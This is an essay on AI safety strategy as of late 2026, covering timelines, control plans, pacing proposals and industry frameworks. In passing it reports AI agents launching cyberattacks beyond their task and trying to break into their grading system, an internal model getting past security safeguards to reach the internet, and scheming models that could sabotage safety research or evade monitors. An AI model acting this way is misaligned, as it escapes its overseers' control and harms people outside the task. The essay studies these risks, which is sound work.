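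Suppose a safety method needs five years of such steps. If work starts in December 2026, the method is ready at the end of 2031. If work starts three years later, it is ready at the end of 2034. Let *T* be the number of years until the dangerous capability arrives. The cost of waiting is then the chance that it arrives between those two dates:

P(*T* > 5) − P(*T* > 8) = P(5 < *T* ≤ 8).

In a simple timeline distribution, the capability has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). The examples here are a short timeline with a median of 4 years and a long one with a median of 20. Both medians fall between the earliest and the most cautious published forecasts. The table adds other medians for comparison.

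| Median wait for the capability | Ready if work starts now | Ready if work starts in three years | Cost of waiting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 0.4% | 3 |
| 2 years | 18% | 6% | 11 |
| 4 years (short timeline) | 42% | 25% | 17 |
| 10 years | 71% | 57% | 13 |
| 20 years (long timeline) | 84% | 76% | 8 |
| 40 years | 92% | 87% | 5 |

If a safety method takes five years to develop, delaying the work most reduces its chance of being ready in time when the median forecast for the AI that needs it is about four and a half years away. If the median is one year, the method will almost certainly be late whenever work starts, so researchers would do better to choose a project that takes six months. If the median is 40 years, the method will probably be ready in time whether work starts now or later. The shortest forecasts therefore don't make the strongest case for starting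 a five-year project.

These distributions are spread out, which limits how much waiting lowers the chance of success. Someone confident that the capability would arrive in 2033 would think that a three-year delay cuts that chance from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Whatever the shape of the distribution, waiting lowers the chance most for people who put a lot of probability on 2032 to 2034, when work started early would be finished in time but work started late would not.

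If the finished method would remove 6% of the risk, the result implies that starting now instead of in three years gives an *r* of roughly 1% on the short timeline and 0.5% on the long one.

Safety work may need a head start of less than five years. Ord noted that examples from business suggest a couple of years at most. If a warning came two years before the capability, a two-year project could wait for it, but a five-year project would have to start earlier. How much lead time matters therefore depends on how suddenly the capability appears.

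Spending more later may not make up for lost time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models safety research as a stock of knowledge that builds up over time. If a company multiplies the share of its computing that goes to safety by *k*, learning speeds up by a factor of

½ + ½√*k*.

In Gan's model, quadrupling the share of a company's computing used for safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Fitting five years of learning into the two years left after a three-year delay would mean learning 2.5 times as fast, which requires 16 times the share. The company uses 5% of its computing for safety in Gan's baseline, so it would need to use 80%. Gan assumed this relationship instead of estimating it from data, and applied it to a period of about 18 months, so the 80% only illustrates how much computing catching up could take.

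One benefit of waiting is that later research may be better. On the short timeline, a project begun now is 1.7 times as likely to be ready as one begun in three years (42% against 25%), and on the long timeline 1.1 times as likely. If waiting three years doubled the value of the finished method, waiting would be better on both timelines. The case for starting now therefore also depends on whether research on today's systems will still be useful later.

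### Is it too early?

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implies two objections to early safety work. One is that the danger is remote, since nobody had even landed on Mars. The other is that early work will address the wrong problem, since a planner on Earth could hardly know what a crowded Martian city would need. The second objection is still serious, but the first has become much weaker since 2015, because even cautious panels of forecasters now give a substantial chance of very capable AI by the late 2030s.

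Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that studying the alignment risks of 2023's models felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He thought those models could not act as coherent agents or deceive anyone, though by September 2026 he thought this had changed. His remark is in tension with Anthropic's 2023 statement that foundational work was already prudent. But biologists learned a great deal about genes from bacteria, because bacteria have genes. Early AI research can likewise be useful if it studies something that simple and advanced systems share, such as how a network stores information, though it can't reveal much about deception if the model it studies is unable to deceive.

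The good behavior of today's models may also be misleading. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, wrote that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, good test results today are weak evidence about how those future models will behave.

The safety organisation Apollo Research has changed its work for this reason. It used to focus on testing models for scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), such tests can't reveal what the next generation of models will do. Its first priority is now to learn whether and how scheming will arise in future systems, by studying how behaviour changes with trends such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks. This answers Ng's objection better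 than more tests of current models would. But trends in behaviour can reverse, as the trend in jailbreak resistance did after 2024.

Gan's model assumes that a month of safety research adds as much knowledge on a weak AI model as on a strong one, and that this knowledge keeps protecting every later model. On those assumptions, a year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Someone who thinks it is too early for safety work would reject both assumptions and expect to learn more from research on stronger models and older findings to stop applying.

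There isn't enough evidence to settle whether safety research in general should be done now or later, but skills seem to last longer than findings. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully what happens inside neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now helps investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems. The team would have been much less useful if it had formed only after the first attack. A team that starts early can also change direction when it learns that it chose the wrong problem.

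### Leaving the research to future AI

Waiting looks more attractive if AI will soon do safety research itself. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, described a scenario in which a leading AI project uses its first human-level systems to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year. In that scenario, a few years of human work now would seem hardly worthwhile.

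AI would speed up some steps of safety research more than others. Suppose a five-year project includes one year of training runs, observation and human checks that AI can't shorten. If AI made the other steps ten times faster, the project would take about 17 months, compared with six months if every step sped up that much. Even a hundredfold speed-up of the other steps would leave slightly more than a year. The same systems would also speed up capability research. There may therefore be little time between the first AI that can do useful safety research and the first that is too dangerous to use without that research.

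Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, predicts that progress after the automation of AI research will be faster if automation comes by 2027 than if it comes by 2035 or 2045. If so, later automation would leave more time to use AI systems for safety research, and because developers could copy these systems at will, money could buy far more research than it can now. Relying on AI for safety work would therefore be most promising on longer timelines, which would also give people more time to do the work themselves.

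People also need to be able to trust safety research done by AI, and a scheming AI could deliberately produce flawed work, such as a monitoring system that misses one way of hiding bad behaviour. Hobbhahn therefore sets two minimum requirements. First, developers must prevent anyone from stealing or secretly retraining the model. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not scheme, or developers must be able to detect its scheming or stop it from succeeding. People have to do this part of the research before they can hand over the rest, so it is the clearest case of work that can't wait for better AI.

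An honest AI could still do poor research. Designing evaluations is a typical task in safety research, and only the best recent model has come close to METR's standard for it. People can check some of an AI's research by experiment, for instance by planting a hidden goal in a model and seeing whether a new method finds it, but they can't run such a test on a claim about systems far more capable than any that exist.

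Checking could also take too long. If experts can check a result in a tenth of the time they would need to produce it, research that would have taken them 100 years would still take them ten years to check. AI could help with the checking, but then people would have to trust that AI.

The essay *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that the prospect of automated research is a reason to start long projects now. Future AI could continue research that people have left unfinished, even if it would have taken people decades to complete. Without that unfinished work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The argument is plausible, but it holds only if the AI can be trusted to follow the direction it is given. Nobody yet knows how much a half-finished research programme would help.

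### How expected dates change the choice of work

The short and long timelines from the earlier calculation also show how much a forecast can change research priorities. The table gives the chance that a piece of work produces useful results before the dangerous capability arrives.

| Time until the work pays off | Short timeline (median 4 years) | Long timeline (median 20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 77% | 95% |
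| 5 years | 42% | 84% |
| 10 years | 18% | 71% |
| 20 years | 3% | 50% |

To be a better choice than an 18-month project, a ten-year project needs more than four times the potential benefit on the short timeline, but only about a third more on the long timeline.

In a January 2025 essay, Hobbhahn outlined a safety plan for a short timeline. He assumed that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company, that the company would accept a delay of no more than three months, and that there would be no major scientific breakthroughs in safety. The plan therefore relies on improving existing tools. Developers would keep models' written reasoning readable, monitor that reasoning and the models' actions, restrict the models as if they might be scheming, and protect them from theft. Hobbhahn considered this a bare minimum and wanted AI companies to publish better plans.

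Less than two years later, part of the plan is already in trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there may be less for a monitor to read. Hobbhahn had allowed for this and proposed relying mainly on restrictions that don't require readable reasoning. Even so, a plan closely tailored to today's technology can become outdated before the date it was written for.

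By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from its long-term effort to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains the move mostly by the company's current need to catch misbehaviour in training and in use, and to find its causes. One would expect this move from people who think time is short, but a team that expected AGI in 2045 might have made it too. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems directly relevant to making AGI go well (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

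Urgent work can crowd out long projects without anybody deciding against them. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from May to September 2026 to free resources for another safety goal. A four-month delay is reasonable, but if every team keeps making such decisions, nobody will do the work that takes ten years.

If AGI is decades away, there is time to explain neural networks fully, found new fields of research and train people who are still at school. Forethought's examples include outreach to students, building up safety research in China and supporting politicians in junior offices who may later hold senior ones. None of these would achieve much by 2027, but people can't postpone them until a long timeline is confirmed, because a programme that takes 15 years has to start 15 years before anyone needs the results. Two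 leading interpretability teams have also moved to nearer-term work, which makes long projects more neglected, so an additional researcher could make more difference there.

Safety work aimed at short timelines often keeps some value if AGI comes late, since the people who do it can move on to other problems. Long projects are harder to adapt if AGI comes early, because many produce little until they are nearly complete. This favours urgent work when the two look equally good.

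### Should short timelines get extra weight?

Some people give short timelines more weight in their plans than their own probability estimates would suggest. Their main reason is that each person's work matters more if AI becomes dangerous soon, because few people can act in time, whereas many others will have joined the effort if it becomes dangerous later.

A researcher who joins the field now will do a larger share of its work before the critical moment if that moment comes sooner, but the size of this effect is easy to overestimate. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 25% a year, the top of the range that Forethought gives for the growth of the effective altruism community, from which many safety researchers have come. If the critical moment comes after one year, the researcher will have done 0.1% of the field's work. If it comes after nine years, the field will be more than seven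 times as large, but the researcher will also have contributed for nine years instead of one. Those nine years are 0.035% of the roughly 25,800 person-years of work the field will have done. The researcher's share is therefore about three times as large in the one-year case, or 1.5 times if the field grows by only 10% a year.

Advanced AI may also be more dangerous if it arrives suddenly, so safety work would have more risk to reduce. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he argued for a balanced mix because the arrival date is so uncertain.

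Forethought's main objection to the extra weight is that preventing AI systems from seizing control is worth more if the world that follows is a good one. Forethought expects that world to be better if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than around 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a small group to take power. Its estimate for 2045 is lower than for 2035, because authoritarian countries may have more influence by then.

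The forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, includes each author's numbers. One author rates the future after 2035 as 1.3 times as valuable as the future after 2027, and the other as 1.5 times. These ratios are similar, although one author's absolute values are four to five times the other's in both cases. One author calls several of the inputs "illegible guesses", so the ratios are best read as opinions.

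If the ratios are right, a person should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk of an AI takeover at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much there. The neglect of short-timeline work could by itself make that much difference. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects on a short timeline. People who want to improve the world after advanced AI arrives, rather than prevent a takeover, might plan for 2045.

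This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Suppose someone gives the 2027 scenario a 15% chance and the 2035 scenario a 30% chance, and could reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario. If the future is 1.4 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario, the 2027 scenario scores 0.15 × 2 = 0.30 and the 2035 scenario scores higher, at 0.30 × 1.4 = 0.42.

Colbourn (2026) argues in *AI Risk timelines* that, because the stakes are so high, the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median. In January 2026 he put the 10% date within the year and called for a global treaty. A commenter objected that the forecasts he cited counted a system as AGI if it passed tests such as a school mathematics exam and a video game, and that passing them would not make it dangerous.

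It is sensible to prepare for a 10% chance of disaster, but not to choose all safety work on that basis. The 10% date is seven months away on the short timeline and three years away on the long one. Treating it as a strict deadline would rule out the five-year safety method on both timelines, even though the method has an 84% chance of being ready in time on the long one.

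## What safety work have these expectations produced?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, published the forecast behind the decision. He gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was moderately confident that the chance was at least 10% and highly confident that it was at least 1%.

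Those 20 years end in 2036, so nobody can yet judge the forecast. Karnofsky's case for funding safety work didn't require the forecast to be exact, because he also argued that hardly anyone was funding the work, which made each extra dollar more useful.

### A four-year team and a research plan

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In response, it set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling such a system. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run many copies of it.

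The team's best-known experiment tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do if AI surpassed them. The researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor, reaching roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but did much worse than it could when trained on correct labels.

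In May 2024, ten months into the four years, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had struggled to get computing time. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%. OpenAI had started the team because of its forecast for superintelligence, but it did not protect the team's budget, even though it had not announced a later forecast.

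Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues. They were planning for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Each of their five assumptions about progress affects what they propose to do:

| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using roughly today's methods | Make these methods safe instead of designing a different kind of AI |
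| Capability won't stop at the human level | Use AI to help people judge work they can't judge alone |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that developers could put in place quickly |
| AI may speed up AI research | Use AI for safety research too, so that it can keep pace |
| Capability won't jump far ahead of growth in computing and research effort | Test safeguards on each generation of models before the next one |

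The last two assumptions are hard to combine. If AI speeds up research, each model may be only a small step beyond the one before, but new models could come too quickly for anyone to finish testing each one. The sudden gains in mathematics that Pachocki reported in 2026 also cast some doubt on the last assumption, because they suggest that steady growth in inputs doesn't guarantee steady growth in every skill.

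### Thresholds instead of dates

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks based on the idea that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do when it does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that a developer specifies in advance a capability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The developer then tests its models for that capability and uses the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. In one such test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

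At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy noted that conditional commitments suit a range of beliefs about AI progress, since they take effect only when a model reaches a capability threshold. Someone who expects a model to reach it in 2027 can sign the same document as someone who expects that in 2045. But the commitments depend on accurate tests for whether a model has reached the threshold, and these tests become less accurate as models learn to recognise them.

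Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known framework. Its most important use so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that it could.

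Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the main protections. Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations, block dangerous requests, and only trusted users get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and its security controls are meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. The next biological threshold concerns better-equipped attackers, such as teams with expert help and moderate resources, and weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic promises to apply protections at least this strong to more uses of the model.

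The roadmap also contains a forecast. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expected to have met most of its goals by then. As of May 2026 they included:

| Target date | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Publish proposals for governments on managing AI risks across the industry |
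| 1 October 2026 | Check systematically that training data and model behaviour fit the company's written principles for Claude |
| 1 January 2027 | Develop a way to test safeguards against misuse that finds more than hundreds of paid outside testers do |
| 1 January 2027 | Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement |
| 1 January 2027 | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for sabotage or theft |
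| 1 July 2027 | Complete most of a long list of security improvements |

Anthropic's deadline for its broadest security goal is therefore some months after the date by which it thinks it might need that security. Anthropic also came to doubt that it could move its research onto isolated networks within one to two years, although it thinks powerful AI may arrive in that time. The forecast clearly influenced the schedule, but engineering limits did too.

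The conditions have also become less strict. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was to pause training if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and put more weight on public goals and regular risk reports. A framework of this kind commits a company more firmly to explaining its decisions than to stopping. Anthropic can revise the roadmap too, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it.

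In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met another of its own thresholds, this one for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Shortly before, METR had estimated that the company's progress had about doubled in pace (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026).

### The pacing proposals of 2026

A single company uses thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. By the summer of 2026, many people in the industry thought frontier AI development as a whole might have to slow down, an idea known as pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a given country or worldwide.

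In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatories at first, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan. The letter's case begins with the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, after which capability could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

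The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development", so that the world would have the option of slowing down. This request was narrower than some headlines suggested, such as ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Such wording probably helped to attract so many signatures, since people could sign whether they wanted a slowdown now or only the ability to order one later.

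The letter also says that the companies don't slow down by themselves because each is under pressure from competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

#### Amodei's speed limit

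In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, so that others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

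In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into five principles for an American law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The most novel is the speed limit, which would require a company that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it to help build stronger ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

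The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 120 days and can do nothing useful towards the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would slow the company by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. The 14-day wait is therefore mostly a trial of the procedure, and Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

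Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. It used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

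OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

#### Limits on loss or computing

A speed limit on AI progress requires a way to measure that progress, and Pachocki suggested pretraining loss. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

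Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out one practical difficulty, which is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one company's system divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 130, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second model looks much closer to a limit of 0.70. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix the problem if the companies also used the same test text.

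Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised more serious objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out. The first is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability scale and o3 scored 149.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

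Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements", and Kaplan named three: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two would be much harder to measure than loss, and METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it would be for outsiders to check how much AI speeds up research.

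*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their chips instead. Each company would log every job it runs, classify it as capability research or other work, and publish the totals. In a hypothetical example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. If research output depends equally on labour and computing, as Cotra assumed, that cut would reduce output by about 45%. The plan also answers the objection about waiting time, because companies would have fewer chips for testing new training methods. Dean and Larsen estimate that strong audits could keep errors to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

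#### The White House accord and the charge of regulatory capture

American policy so far relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before those standards are settled.

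Some critics think binding rules would mainly benefit the companies that ask for them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, such as rules so expensive to follow that small competitors give up. Karpf (2026) has a related worry, though he favours regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he points out that the man calling for a slower race was winning it, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

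The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Testing and audits have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June version of Amodei's proposals, required testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing, which would spare most small developers. A waiting period hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with the law to protect AI companies from lawsuits (both passages quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). A company that wanted protection from competition and liability would be unlikely to ask for either. The suspicion is still a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to draft the law.

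Others object that an American slowdown would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would slow China as well, since Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and might steal their algorithms or weights. This seems right as long as China is behind, but if a slowdown lasted long enough for Chinese companies to catch up, they would no longer depend on American progress.

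### People, money and papers

AI safety work has no agreed definition, so estimates of its size differ greatly. In a 2022 forum post, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and about 100 on related subjects such as policy. In a 2025 update, he estimated about 600 and 500. The total grew by roughly 40% a year, though some of that growth may come from better counting. He counted the staff of specialised organisations and of safety teams at AI companies, which leaves out many academics who work on the subject part-time.

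Anthropic's latest staffing changes are large compared with those numbers. Constantin reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards work in recent months, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capability leads. A hundred people is a sixth of McAleese's technical total for 2025. But many of them will work on security, which his count may not include, and reassigning staff is easier to reverse than hiring specialists.

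Counts of papers depend even more on the definition of safety. The specialist count quoted in the first section reached just over 400 papers and posts in 2022. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, whose count also covers subjects such as fairness and reliability, found about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, about 5,000 a year. Even by that broad definition, safety was only about 2% of AI research. Both counts end before the current wave, so they are little help in measuring it.

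Funding for safety work has grown fastest. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation together gave about $460 million in 2025 and plan to give $1.6 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, or about $460 for every dollar of those grants. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the capital spending also pays for ordinary cloud services and the grants exclude AI companies' own safety spending. Even if total safety spending were ten times the grants, it would be about 2% of the capital spending.

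Computing power would give a better comparison, since both kinds of research need it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic commits to showing how it allocates its computing power, and it wants independent evaluators to monitor that measure. If other companies did the same, outsiders could see whether they were keeping promises like OpenAI's 20%.

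Limiting capability research while exempting safety research would require a clear line between the two, which is difficult to draw. Westover and Sheffield (2026) conclude in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that no definition can perfectly identify the work that ends up improving capability. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety. If the line proved too hard to enforce, they would consider removing the exemption for narrow safety work, so a strict limit might restrict safety research too.

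### Forecasts, incidents and outside pressure

Much of this activity followed events, so forecasts don't account for all of it. Amodei's changes of position give some idea of how much forecasts and events each mattered. Anthropic considered its 2023 forecast enough to justify safety research, but Amodei now says that a slowdown at that time made little sense because researchers could have learned little from such weak models.

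In 2025, on the basis of forecasts alone, Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Amodei explains that the company could not yet tell what form the risks would take and feared that stricter rules would miss them. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, citing the hacking skill that Mythos Preview had by then demonstrated.

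Three months later, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. In that incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, the agents also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident mattered to him because he expected AI to keep improving. Someone who expected it to stop could have treated the incident as a bug to fix.

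OpenAI had a more direct reason to delay training of its most powerful models in September. Lotz reports that an internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic says that no incident caused its own delay in November. The cause of the July letter is less clear. ABC7 linked it to a security incident at OpenAI, but the signatories mentioned only the prospect of automated research.

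Governments have also put pressure on AI companies. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. The effect of public concern is harder to trace. More than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but the companies continued their work.

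Amodei thinks job applicants and customers matter more than people realise. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some applicants name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Investors may discourage such practices. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Straits Times links the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days with pressure to release new models.

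The sequence suggests that funders paid for most of the early research and training because of forecasts, when there were few incidents to respond to. Restrictions on training and releasing models came mainly after there was evidence that models could do harm. Even then, forecasts affected how seriously people took an incident in which little had gone wrong.

### Does safety work feed the race?

Some of the best-funded safety research takes place at companies that are racing to build more capable AI. Critics argue that this research speeds up the race by attracting talented people to those companies, reassuring customers and governments, and often improving the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it then helped to turn text predictors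 into chatbots that millions of people would pay for. Anthropic argues that it is real safety research because later safety methods depended on it, which can be true even if it also sped up the race.

Anthropic's main reply is that safety research needs frontier models. The worst problems may appear late in AI's development, and some safety methods, such as having two models debate each other in front of a human judge, work only with capable models. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow, and if large models are dangerous, they will need large models to demonstrate it. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, listed "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities" as a safety task because a failed training run or a missed technical breakthrough would harm the company's safety work.

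The argument has become stronger since 2023, because recent models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. It is a stronger argument that safety researchers need access to frontier models than that they need to work for a company that builds them. Anthropic argued that access through an ordinary customer interface is not enough, since research on a model's internal workings or training requires the model itself. Embedded evaluators could partly solve this. If METR can work inside Anthropic with an employee's access, safety researchers could in principle do the same at any developer, but only if the developer agrees or the law requires it.

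Whether the bargain is worthwhile depends on how much sooner the extra competition makes AI dangerous and how much access to frontier models improves the research. Nobody has measured either effect. On the short timeline from the previous section, which has a four-year median, a five-year safety project has a 42% chance of being ready in time. If one more company at the frontier shortens the median by six months, the chance falls to 37%. To make up for that, access to frontier models would have to shorten the project by about seven and a half months or make the finished method about 13% more effective.

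Anthropic gave up some speed early on by delaying the release of Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic now leads the field, and Amodei admits to "a real tension" because a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates everyone.

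Mowshowitz thinks the result is a bad trade. He argues that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the best of those practices are woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for leading rather than keeping up. A company that needs a frontier model for its research does not need the best one, and a six-week delay that leaves Anthropic in front is only weak evidence that it would give up the lead for safety.

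## Does the case for safety work hold if the forecasts are wrong?

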